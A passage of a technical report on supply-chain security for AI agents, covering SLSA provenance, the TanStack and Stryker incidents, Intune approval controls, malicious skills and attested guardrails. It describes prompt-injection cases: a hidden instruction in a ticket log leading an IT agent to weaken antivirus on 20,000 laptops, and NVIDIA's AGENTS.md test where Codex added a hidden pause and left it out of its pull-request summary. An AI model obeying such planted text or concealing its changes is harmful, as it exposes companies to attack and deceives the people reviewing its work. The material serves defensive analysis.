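| Workflow | release.yml | Which step of the workflow uploaded the package |
| Branch | main | Whether the package matches the code on that branch |
| Package hash | The hash of the malicious package | How the package got its contents |

The SLSA specification requires the build platform to supply most of the provenance record itself, but lets a project's own build steps report the name and hash of what they produced. Code running inside the build can therefore report a malicious package as the output.

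Now take a careful verifier that receives a package x with provenance P and signature σ. It expects builder b, repository r, workflow w and branch m, and accepts the package only if

Verify(pk, P, σ) succeeds, H(x) = P.hash, P.builder = b, P.repository = r, P.workflow = w and P.branch = m.

All six conditions held for the malicious versions. SLSA recommends checking that a package came from the expected builder and repository, not just that it has a valid attestation. This check would have rejected Cline 2.3.0, which had no provenance. SLSA acknowledges that it would have passed the TanStack packages, because they came from the expected pipeline, even though that pipeline was running unexpected code. pnpm's no-downgrade rule would also have passed them.

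Remote attestation of the build machine would probably not have helped either, because the job restored the poisoned files after the start-up measurement.

### SLSA Build Levels 2 and 3

SLSA grades how far a verifier can rely on provenance. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. It may be unsigned, and it is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform such as GitHub's generates and signs the provenance, so any later change to the package or the provenance can be detected. The platform must also have some safeguard against a project's build steps tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. Level 2 is meant to deter people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

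Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform must prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project, and must prevent build steps from accessing the secret used to sign provenance. Forging provenance should then require exploiting a platform flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

Level 2 still helps against an impostor who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name, because the impostor cannot produce provenance from TanStack's repository. But at Level 2 the verifier has to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 the verifier trusts the platform instead. At TanStack, a stranger could also influence the build through the cache.

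After the attack, several reports described the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The attestations were valid, but SLSA's own analysis puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, not Level 3.

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because a signature check doesn't show which level a build meets. That depends on how the build platform works, which someone has to assess separately. Under the SLSA specification, each verifier keeps its own list of builders and the highest level at which it trusts each one. The specification's sample list includes a builder that claims Level 3 but that the verifier trusts only to Level 2. Provenance from that builder would pass the signature check either way. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck for a talk to the security organisation OWASP, says that most teams mean Level 2 when they say "SLSA". The TanStack attack depended on the absence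 of isolation that Level 3 requires and Level 2 does not.

### Isolating builds and protecting the signing key

According to SLSA, the attack violated three of the Level 3 isolation rules. Under these rules, a build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or influence the environment of a later build.

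The cache rule alone would have blocked this route, because the attacker's files could not have passed from the size-measuring job to the release job. SLSA's test for a safe cache is that a build produces identical output with or without it, and TanStack's release job failed that test.

A Level 3 platform protects the signing key by signing in its control plane, the part that starts jobs and records what they do. The key must be in secure storage that only the build service can use. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else wrote, so their own build steps never handle the signing identity. They must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

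Moving TanStack's signing key to a separate job would not have stopped this attack unless the cache had also been isolated. The attacker's code could not have reached the key, but it could have altered each package before the release job handed it over for signing. The second job would have signed the altered package, and the provenance would again have been true. Isolating the cache alone would have stopped this attack, but it would have left the key exposed to other hostile code in the build, such as a malicious dependency.

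The Level 3 rule also covers only the secret behind the provenance. The token for uploading to npm is in principle a separate credential, although at TanStack one identity token served both purposes. A thief who could only upload could still publish a package, but it would lack Level 3 provenance. Users would be safe only if npm or their installer refused packages without it.

GitHub changed its defaults in June 2026. GitHub (2026) announced a new version of its standard component for fetching code that refuses common forms of the pattern that let the stranger's code run. Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job can no longer write to the main branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it. This restriction would have blocked the TanStack attack. By the same rule, a job that starts whenever a stranger opens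 an issue, like Cline's triage agent, should also lose write access to the cache.

The change is narrower than the Level 3 rule, which covers all builds. Jobs that start on a schedule or after a merge can still write to the cache. An agent that runs every night and reads the latest public issues would keep write access, because GitHub's rule depends on who can start the job, not on whose text the agent reads. If the agent had a shell, a hidden instruction in an issue could still lead it to poison the cache. GitHub has also proposed a setting that would let projects give individual workflows and jobs read-only access to the cache, or no access.

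### What Level 3 cannot vouch for

SLSA Level 3 is meant to ensure only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". It does not require the platform to prevent a project from setting up a risky build. The build levels therefore did not cover TanStack's choice of trigger, although Level 3 would have blocked what the attacker did next. The levels also don't cover dependencies, so a Level 3 package may include others with no provenance.

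Level 3 would have the same gap if an AI agent ran inside the build. It bars outside influence on a build unless the build itself requests it. If a project's release workflow has an agent read public issues and fix the code before packaging, the project has requested that influence. The platform could isolate the build perfectly and record it accurately while the agent followed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in an issue.

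SLSA's *Source* requirements, another part of the specification, cover how code gets into a repository. They have four levels. Level 1 calls for version control, Level 2 for a reliable history with signed records of each change, and Level 3 for continuous enforcement of the project's own rules. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval does not count.

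These rules would not have stopped the TanStack attack. The malicious code never entered the main branch, and the merges that started the release jobs were legitimate. Even if a verifier had demanded proof of two-party review for the exact source version named in the provenance, that proof could have been genuine. The only discrepancy was between the packages and what that source should have produced, which an independent rebuild could have exposed.

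Under the source rules, a project may also let a "trusted robot" merge changes without two-party review. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. The definition requires that nobody can single-handedly influence the robot's identity or code, but it does not cover the text that the robot reads. That is reasonable for a program with fixed behaviour, but a coding agent could meet the definition and still obey an instruction in a bug report. If a project exempted such an agent from two-party review, a stranger's bug report could lead the agent to merge a change that no second reviewer had seen.

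SolarWinds is the best-known earlier case of a malicious update with a correct signature. In 2020 the company sent customers of Orion, its network-management software, updates that contained a back door. The attackers had broken into the build platform and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its own certificate, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. The SolarWinds attackers had more access than the TanStack attackers, who only got code into individual jobs. SLSA suggests its higher build levels would have made such an intrusion harder, but warns that Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself.

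### Two publishing runs that failed

Both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". npm received packages from the first run at 19:20:39, eight seconds before GitHub recorded the failure, and from the second at 19:26:14, six seconds before that run failed. In a normal TanStack release, failed tests prevent publication, so a failed run should not publish a new package.

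The usual tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether the run succeeded. SLSA argues that an alert on publications from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. The estimate of detection within minutes is sound, and an automatic block after the first failure might have prevented the second batch. The saving of hours is less certain, because an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the second batch, and much of the remaining delay came from removing them. npm does not let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to deprecate the versions and ask npm's security team to take them down.

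The check would also have to wait for the run to finish. Both runs were still in progress when the packages reached npm, so neither had a final status. npm could hold each new version until its run had succeeded, or TanStack could set up an alarm that compared each published version with its run's final status afterwards. Linsley suggests looking instead for publications from an unexpected step of the workflow. That could work before the run ends, but npm would need more information than the workflow's name.

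A more careful attacker would have left neither sign. TanStack considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the project's own publishing step would have run, and the malicious packages might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack also objects that trusted publishing does not include a review of each release. Staged publishing, which npm introduced the same month, adds one. A maintainer would surely have questioned 84 unexpected versions from two failed runs. One altered package in a routine release that passed its tests would be much harder to spot, particularly if the maintainer relied on its provenance.

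## The Stryker attack of March 2026 and the misuse of corporate device management

On 11 March 2026 attackers used a corporate device management service to erase machines at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The intruders at Cline and TanStack had to publish a package and wait for people to install it, but a company's laptops and phones already accept whatever its management service sends them. Nobody has reported that an AI agent was involved in the Stryker attack, but companies are starting to let agents use the kind of administrator account that the attackers misused.

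### How a command reaches a company's machines

A device comes under management when its user or the IT department enrols it. It then regularly contacts the management service and carries out any instructions waiting there. In Microsoft's Intune, these instructions can install applications, run scripts, change security settings or erase the device. Intune manages Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS and Android devices, as Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* notes, and some of them are employees' own phones.

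The device checks that an instruction comes from the management service over an authenticated connection, but not which administrator gave it. Microsoft's cloud services check the administrator. Entra, the identity service, handles the login, and Intune compares the requested action with the administrator's role. If both checks pass, Intune sends the command as its own, so a laptop cannot distinguish a real administrator from an intruder using the same account. The laptop also cannot require approval from whoever is holding it, because a company must be able to erase a stolen laptop.

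A new security setting is a policy update. A wipe command does not set a lasting rule, but it goes through the same channel and requires the same administrator rights.

### The attack of 11 March

Stryker reported a "global disruption" to its Microsoft environment in a securities filing. Employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia found that their work devices had been erased overnight, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack*. Reddit comments cited by Tom's Hardware suggested that the attack had also hit employees' personal devices, and that some people could no longer log in to their accounts because the wipe had removed two-factor authentication from their phones.

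The attack interrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) report that hospitals had to reschedule some operations that relied on personalised implants, although the company's products remained safe to use. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, describes the impact as material. Gross profit fell to 63.3% of sales, from 63.8% a year earlier, mainly because of idle production time. By 11 May the factories were fully operational again, but the investigation was still open.

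A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility. The US Justice Department attributes Handala's websites to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

### What Stryker has confirmed

Reports conflicted at first on whether the attackers had used Intune or malware. A source told the security journalist Brian Krebs that the attackers had apparently sent Intune's remote wipe command to every connected device. Researchers at Cisco Talos also thought the attackers had probably reached the Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. On 19 March, however, the Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack". Vicens (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* that a spokesperson attributed the same description to an FBI affidavit.

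In a letter of 16 March signed by its chief executive, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attacker had used Intune to wipe its internal virtual infrastructure, which put laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers out of action. The letter also said that the attacker had deployed no malware. Stryker corrected this a week later in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which disclosed that investigators had found a malicious file the attacker used to run commands and hide their activity. According to the report, the disruption also reached beyond the Microsoft environment to the wider corporate network.

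Both accounts can be true if the attackers used the file to stay hidden and Intune to erase the devices. Stryker has not said that the file erased anything, and the Justice Department's announcement does not describe the malware it mentions.

The number of devices wiped is less certain. Handala claimed to have wiped over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports that a source told BleepingComputer the figure was almost 80,000. None of Stryker's statements cited here gives a number. Stryker has about 56,000 employees, so the lower figure would mean about 1.4 devices per person and the higher one about 3.6. Handala also claimed to have shut offices in 79 countries, but Tom's Hardware reports that Stryker operates in 61. Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar warned in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack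 on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* that such groups often exaggerate. The lower figure is more plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source.

The same source said that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, which has the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft environment. The Intune administrator role does not normally include the right to do that, so the account probably had other rights, or the attackers took a further step that nobody has described. Either role was enough to carry out the wipe, according to researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*. How the attackers got the first account is not public.

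### CISA's alert of 18 March

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged companies to tighten control over their device-management systems. It made three recommendations:

- Give each administrative role only the permissions it needs, and limit which users and devices it can affect.
- Require a login method that resists phishing, and control access to privileged accounts more strictly.
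- Require a second administrator's approval for sensitive changes, such as wiping devices, deploying scripts or altering roles.

Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to the alert, but it doesn't identify which of these measures Stryker lacked. Its advice follows guidance that Microsoft (2026) published a few days earlier. Microsoft also suggests granting powerful roles only for a limited time and accepting administrators' logins only from devices that comply with company policy.

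The last of these, a strict device check, comes closest to remote attestation. It could have blocked the login if the attackers sent the wipe command from their own computer with stolen credentials. But they were also running commands inside Stryker's systems, so they may have had access to an approved machine. Stryker has not said where the wipe command came from.

### A hypothetical: the hijacked IT agent

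In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described an attack in which the attackers did use AI. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used it to speed up a compromise involving ConnectWise, a supplier of remote-management software. In the hypothetical case that follows, an attacker instead hijacks an agent that belongs to the victim.

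Suppose a company with 20,000 laptops has an agent that handles support tickets and adjusts device settings. The agent runs on a company server under an Intune administrator's account. Microsoft does not allow agents with their own identities to hold the Global Administrator role and several other powerful roles, but that restriction does not apply here because the agent uses a person's account.

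A ticket arrives about an accounting program that keeps crashing. The attached log file contains a hidden instruction to exempt the program's folder from antivirus scanning on every laptop. An attacker could later put malware in that folder. The agent follows the instruction and submits the policy change to Intune.

| Check | What it examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Whether the account has a valid session that meets the company's conditions | The administrator logged in that morning with a security key, and the agent is using that session |
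| Authorisation | Whether the role may change antivirus settings on these laptops | The role covers all 20,000 |
| Message authentication or signature | Whether the instruction came unaltered from the management service | Intune did send it, and nobody changed it on the way |
| Attestation of the agent's server | Which firmware, operating system and agent program the server loaded | All match the approved measurements |
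| Attestation of the laptops | What each laptop loaded at start-up | All are healthy, and the antivirus exemption does not alter these measurements |

Every check correctly passes, and the change reaches every laptop, even though the attacker controls only the agent's inputs (degree 1).

Phishing-resistant login protects the administrator's sign-in, but the agent starts work after that, so the attacker never has to steal a password or defeat the security key. A company can have its Windows laptops reject PowerShell scripts that lack a trusted publisher's signature. This would block a script the agent had just written, provided that the agent could not use the signing key. It would not block the antivirus exemption, which is a setting, because the administrator does not sign each setting individually.

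A narrower role would limit the damage. If the agent could change settings on only 50 test laptops, the authorisation check would block the order for the other 19,950. The company could also give the agent no right to change antivirus settings on any laptop. Both restrictions work even if nobody detects the hidden text.

The laptops' compliance checks might detect weakened protection later, if the company had written a rule requiring that protection. But an agent with a broad Intune role might be able to change that rule too.

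### Multi Admin Approval

Intune's Multi Admin Approval is a form of threshold approval, in which a change needs the consent of two accounts. A company has to switch it on by creating an access policy for each type of change it wants to protect. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* sets out the procedure:

1. An administrator submits a change with a written justification, and Intune holds it back.
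2. A different administrator, from the group of approvers assigned to that type of change, approves or rejects it.
3. After approval, the first administrator returns and selects "Complete". Only then does Intune apply the change.

The documentation lists eight types, including applications, Windows scripts, compliance policies, configuration policies made through Intune's settings catalogue, administrators' roles, and the wiping, retiring or deleting of devices. The access policies are also on the list, so one administrator cannot switch the protection off alone. Even a Global Administrator needs someone else's approval. Microsoft says the rule also applies to commands sent through Intune's programming interface, which is how an agent would probably send them.

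Approval policies do not cover app protection policies, which control how company data moves between apps. In March 2026 a user pointed out to Microsoft (2026) that no approval policy existed for Autopilot reset, a function that returns a Windows computer to a clean working state. The user argued that resetting many computers at once could do as much damage as wiping them. Microsoft thanked the user for the feedback, and its documentation lists only wipe, retire and delete as protected device actions.

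The procedure is also slow. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and a request expires if nobody takes further action on it within three days. A company may want an emergency route around approval, which Microsoft advises it to document and review after each use. An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to that route can also bypass approval.

In the hypothetical, an approval policy for configuration changes would have required a second administrator to review the antivirus exemption. That administrator could have asked why one crashing program called for a change on 20,000 laptops. But the hijacked agent would have written the justification, and it could have described the exemption as a routine fix.

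Requiring a second account to approve wipe commands could also have stopped an attacker with only one stolen Intune account at Stryker. It is not publicly known whether the company had turned this requirement on. The attackers reportedly had a Global Administrator account, which would have let them get around it. A Global Administrator can normally create another account and add it to the approvers' group, so the attackers could then have submitted the wipe with one account and approved it with the other. To prevent this, a company has to protect the membership of that group as carefully as the wipe command.

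### When one agent or one host can use both accounts

Intune enforces the separation between accounts but cannot verify that two accounts belong to two independent people. Suppose the company in the hypothetical gives its agent a second account so that routine changes don't have to wait for approval. The hijacked agent can then submit the exemption with account A, approve it with account B and complete it with account A. Intune's log shows a request and an approval from different administrators, as the rule requires, but the attacker still needs only degree 1.

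Companies have a practical reason to set things up this way. *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, a guide from the software vendor Plentics, warns that a recent change in how Intune enforces approval affects automation scripts and third-party patching tools. An automated tool that used to finish in minutes may now have to wait for a person's approval. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* cautions that putting the wrong accounts in the approvers' group can let unauthorised scripts and apps through.

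Using two agents does not solve the problem if they run on the same host. An attacker with degree 3, control of the operating system, can copy both agents' session tokens from memory and act as either. The same applies to a person who keeps an ordinary administrator account and an approver account open on one laptop. A second approval adds little if one break-in gives an attacker both accounts. An attacker on the approver's machine might also alter what the screen shows.

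The same text can hijack two agents even if they run on separate hosts. If the approving agent reads the original ticket or the first agent's justification, it may also receive the hidden instruction.

Microsoft offers an agent that helps with approvals but leaves the decision to a person. Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* describes a preview feature that assesses requests to run PowerShell scripts and recommends approval or rejection. According to Microsoft's *Change Review Agent*, an administrator starts it manually, and it runs under an Intune administrator's account. It combines the request with information from Microsoft's security and identity services. MSEndpointMgr's hands-on review, *Security Copilot agents in the Intune admin center* (2026), found that it assesses up to ten requests per run and approves nothing automatically.

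The extra information could help an approver who does not read PowerShell well. It might include recent suspicious activity on the requester's account. But an attacker who writes the script also controls part of what the agent reads, and could try to plant an instruction in a comment. If the approver accepts every recommendation without looking at the script, the second check depends on the agent not following that instruction.

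A company can keep the approvals independent by barring agents from the approvers' group and having approvers work on separate, tightly controlled computers. It can also require a fresh login with a physical security key before each approval session, so that a hijacked agent cannot start a session on its own. The approver should see the exact settings and the number of affected devices directly from Intune, because a hijacked agent may have written the request's summary.

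## Malicious updates to an agent's own instructions and software

An attacker can also use an update to change the instructions an agent reads or the libraries it runs on. This affects how the agent uses every permission it has, including any permission to publish software or change settings on thousands of laptops.

### The AGENTS.md demonstration

Many coding agents look in a project for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers explain how the project is organised and which conventions to follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, treats this file as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used the file to redirect Codex.

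The team wrote a small program in the Go language that printed "Hello, World!" and made it depend on a malicious library of their own. Codex worked on the project in an isolated container with internet access switched off. A developer asked it to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". The attack then went as follows:

1. The build step ran the library's code.
2. The library looked for an environment variable that identifies Codex's containers. If the variable was missing, as on an ordinary developer's machine, the library did nothing unusual.
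3. Inside Codex's container, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md. The file ordered any agent to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program, to ignore the user's actual request and to keep the pause out of every summary and commit message.
4. Codex added the pause, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it.
5. The summary of the resulting pull request left the pause out.

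In the altered program that NVIDIA reproduces, the greeting is still "Hello, World!". The file also contained an instruction for Codex to describe the pull request in the words of the original request, so a developer who read only the description could have approved a change they never asked for. Anyone who read the code would have seen both the pause and the comment. NVIDIA gives one example from mid-2025 and no success rate, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often Codex would follow such instructions today.

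One of the defences NVIDIA suggests is to have dedicated security agents review pull requests written by AI. But these agents would read the same code, and in this test a comment in the code was enough to influence the summary.

### OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the developer could see the change in the code. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be running code in the container.

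OpenAI's reply is convincing when the library and the agent have the same rights. A library that can write AGENTS.md can probably edit the program's source files too. But an agent often has rights that a library lacks. With internet access off, the library could not contact anyone, while Codex could still submit a pull request to the developer. The agent's change also becomes part of the project's own code, so it would remain after someone removed the library.

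eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers demonstrated persistent prompt injection through AGENTS.md files that an attacker could write to. In response, OpenAI tightened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input.

Real attackers have used similar files. In an attack that StepSecurity analysed in June 2026, a rule file for the coding tool Cursor presented the malware as a required step in project setup. The attackers also included an editor task that ran the same malware, without an AI agent, when someone opened the folder. That month, Microsoft took down some of its GitHub repositories after attackers compromised 73 of its open-source projects, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft restores some GitHub repos* (2026). 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that the malware stole credentials when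 people opened the projects in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

### Microsoft's agent-framework package

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of its main Python package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the first, version 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The quarantine did not remove the attacker's permission to publish, and two minutes later the attacker published version 1.26.2, which contained the same program under different file names and stayed up for about eight minutes.

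The package normally has about 6,900 downloads a day, which would mean fewer than 200 in that time. TechRadar estimates about 150.

The attacker used a Python feature that runs certain files whenever Python starts. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) explains that starting Python in an affected environment was enough to run the attacker's code, even if nobody used the framework. Both versions still installed the genuine core of the framework, so agents built on it kept working normally.

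Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the malware collected environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN or SECRET, read the environments of up to 300 other processes and copied credential files for Azure, Git, Docker and other services. It also tried to obtain new identity tokens from Azure and, in its second version, from GitHub. Nobody has confirmed that any of these requests succeeded. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports that the security company JFrog found the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed and would have failed.

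Microsoft confirmed on 25 November that both uploads were unauthorised. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, writes that the malicious code was in the published packages, not the source repository. He advises anyone who installed either version to rebuild from a clean image and replace every credential the environment could access. Microsoft had closed the repository as a precaution and reopened it on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*.

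None of these reports explains how the attacker got the right to publish. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack was listed as a maintainer of the package. The attacker probably published from that account, but only PyPI's upload log could confirm this.

Checking for provenance would not have exposed the malicious versions, because the last clean version, 1.26.0, also lacked it. A rule like pnpm's no-downgrade setting would have had no provenance to compare.

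Companies that had fixed, or pinned, the package at version 1.26.0 did not receive the malicious releases, and Taylor recommends staying on that version. But some of its dependencies can still change. Version 1.26.0 accepts any release below 2.0 of four packages that install with it, and SafeDep found that the suspicious account could publish those packages too. None of the four had a new release by 18 November. To pin the dependencies as well, a company has to record the exact version and hash of each one.

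The published analyses describe stolen credentials, not altered instructions. But malicious code inside an agent process could add a line to the system prompt each time the process called the model, without changing the prompt file on disk.

### Skills that turned malicious later

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent follows to do a particular task, such as deploying a website. Researchers at Zenity Labs found attackers copying skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and publishing them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that once a copy had gained enough installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them elsewhere.

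One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but the number of victims is unknown. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users have to delete installed copies themselves.

A publisher's signature would not have stopped this, because the same publisher could have signed both the harmless version and the malicious one. A hash of the reviewed version would have helped, because the agent's software could have used it to refuse any changed version until someone had reviewed it.

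Companies also distribute skills centrally. Microsoft (2026) described a way for agents to fetch skills from a server when they need them, so that a central team can publish a skill once for all its agents. An attacker who controls that server could change the instructions of every agent that uses it, unless the agents' software checks each skill against an approved hash.

### What can be signed or measured

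A company can sign or hash most of what it installs in an agent.

| Part of the agent | Useful check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Compare the hash of every package, including dependencies, with a reviewed list | Malicious code that the reviewers overlooked |
| System prompt | Hash the full text just before it goes to the model | Instructions in anything else the model reads |
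| Tool code | Hash the program files behind each tool | Harmful use of an unchanged tool |
| Skills and AGENTS.md | Load only the versions that reviewers approved | The same instructions in another file or a code comment |
| Managed settings | Accept only settings signed with the administrators' key | A harmful setting that an administrator signed by mistake |

Managed settings are rules, such as which commands an agent may run, that a company's administrators set and the agent cannot override. They are useful only if the agent cannot edit them. NVIDIA recommends limiting which configuration files an agent can write to and using separate security software to protect them. The software that checks these rules also needs to run outside the agent process, because a malicious package in that process could otherwise switch the checks off.

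### Comparing an agent with its approved version

In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, a monitor just before the agent's model ran the check that caught swapped models and altered prompts. The check also covered a web-search tool, which the researchers replaced with one that returned false content and an instruction to leak data. The check raised the share of these attacks stopped from 81% to 100%. All the system's checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with a model call lasting a second or more.

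The monitor recognised the tool by its module and function names, not by a hash of its code, so an update that changed the code but kept the names would have passed. The malicious agent-framework releases would also have passed, because they did not change the model, the tools or the prompt.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that they did not measure program files, containers or the host, and their monitor ran in the agent's own process. They suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but have not built it.

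The check ran only once per request, when the request first entered the simulated federation. If the first agent passed the task on, nobody checked the configuration of the agents that received it. A real deployment would need to repeat the check for each of them.

In the researchers' released software package, an agent's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Other organisations can compare these values with a report the agent sends with each request. Anyone who can issue these tokens can approve a new prompt, so a company should not give that right to an agent that reads outside text.

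### Later files, memory and retrieved text

The system prompt is only part of what the model reads. At step t of a task, the full input is roughly

x_t = P || F_t || M_t || R_t || u,

where P is the system prompt, F_t the instruction files, M_t the agent's stored memory, R_t the text it has retrieved and u the user's request. Checking H(P) fixes the first part only. An attacker who can change any of the other parts may change the agent's behaviour without affecting the hash.

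Instruction files are the easiest of these to check. In NVIDIA's test, the library created AGENTS.md during the build, so a measurement taken when the container started would have missed it. But the file was not under version control, so Codex would have ignored it if it had loaded only instruction files that matched a reviewed version in the repository. This check would have worked only if the library could not alter the software enforcing it.

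Memory is harder to check because the agent writes it while working. Suppose an agent reads a forged e-mail and stores the note "the security team lets urgent releases skip the tests". A week later it reads the note and skips the tests. Nobody could have approved a hash of the memory in advance, since the memory is supposed to change. The agent process could sign each note, but the signature would only show that the agent wrote it. Recording which document each note came from is more useful, because staff could then find and delete everything the agent learned from the forged e-mail.

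Retrieved text, like the supplier's poisoned document in the earlier example, has no approved hash to compare it with. A company can instead restrict what the agent may do after reading it. Microsoft (2026) argues that defensive prompts and hand-written lists of permitted actions fail silently once someone hides an instruction in an issue or an e-mail. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework. FIDES tracks untrusted data and limits how the agent can use it. This kind of restriction can work even if the model treats the hidden instruction as legitimate.

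### Can an agent verify its operator's instructions?

Signing the operator's instructions seems simpler. Suppose a release agent receives the instruction m, "publish version 2.4.2 now", with a signature σ. The agent knows its operator's public key, pk. It calls a tool that runs Verify(pk, m, σ), and the tool returns "signature valid".

Now suppose an attacker controls the host's operating system (degree 3). The agent cannot rely on the tool's answer, for the following reasons:

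1. The model knows about the instruction, the key and the result of the check only through the text it receives.
2. All of this text passes through the host, so the attacker can change any of it.
3. The attacker can therefore show the model a false instruction together with the words "signature valid", just as if the operator had signed it.
4. The model's decision depends only on its input and on chance.

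If the model would obey a properly signed instruction with probability p, it will also obey the false one with probability p. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* describes the same trade-off, but here cryptographic proof can't remove it, because the attacker controls what the model learns about the proof.

The third step is the weakest. The attacker can fake the words "signature valid" but cannot produce a genuine signature for a false instruction. A model running on another company's uncompromised servers could in principle verify the signature without the tool. It would need to know the operator's key from a source outside the host, such as its training, and multiply very long numbers thousands of times without a mistake. The attacker could still resend an old instruction that the operator had signed. The model could not easily detect this, because the host also supplies the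 date and any record of earlier instructions.

Even a model that detected every forgery could not protect the company from an attacker at degree 3, who can copy the agent's credentials and publish the release without going through the model.

The argument does not apply to an attacker who controls only the agent's inputs (degree 1). There, ordinary code in the agent process can verify the signature and discard a false instruction before the model sees it. The code should make this decision rather than the model, because an attacker can write "signature valid" in a document and the model might mistake it for the signature-checking tool's output.

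### Moving the check to separate hardware

A separate device that the attacker cannot alter could verify signatures. It would correctly report that the signature on a false instruction was invalid, but the report would reach the model through the host, where the attacker could change "invalid" to "valid". The device could sign its report, but the agent would then need a trustworthy way to check that signature too.

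A separate device helps if it controls the action as well as the check. Suppose the device holds the only key for signing releases. Before signing a package, it requires the operator's signature on both the package's hash and a nonce it just generated. The attacker can still deceive the agent, but cannot get a malicious package signed unless the operator approves its hash. The nonce prevents the attacker from reusing an old approval.

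This arrangement works only if users' installers reject packages without the device's signature and the operator reviews and approves each package on a machine outside the attacker's control. Approving every release takes time, but if the operator instead signed a general permission to publish nightly versions, an attacker could use that permission to publish a malicious one.

The company could also move the whole agent process into hardware that isolates it from the host's operating system. If the connection to the model were also protected, the attacker could no longer change the tool's answer on its way to the model. The agent could reliably recognise its operator's signed instructions, but it would still have to read bug reports, e-mails and web pages that the operator had not signed.

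## Agents inside attested hardware: Proof-of-Guardrail and Omega

Isolated hardware can protect an agent from the machine around it, but people outside still need a way to verify what is running inside. Proof-of-Guardrail lets an agent's users check that its developer runs the safety filter they advertise. Omega lets a company run agents in a cloud whose operator it doesn't trust. A release agent could use parts of both systems, though neither was designed for software releases.

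### A filter that users can check

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's messages and tool calls, using fixed rules or another model, and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Someone who uses another person's agent over the internet cannot tell whether its guardrail is running. The developer could publish the whole agent, but its prompts may be trade secrets. Attesting a secret program would not help much because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a verifier who doesn't know the code cannot conclude that it has any particular safety property.

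The solution proposed by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, is to attest only a public part of the program. This part, the wrapper f, contains the guardrail and handles everything that passes between the private agent and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts f in a trusted execution environment, and the platform records its measurement, m.
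2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The platform does not measure the agent, so its prompts stay secret.
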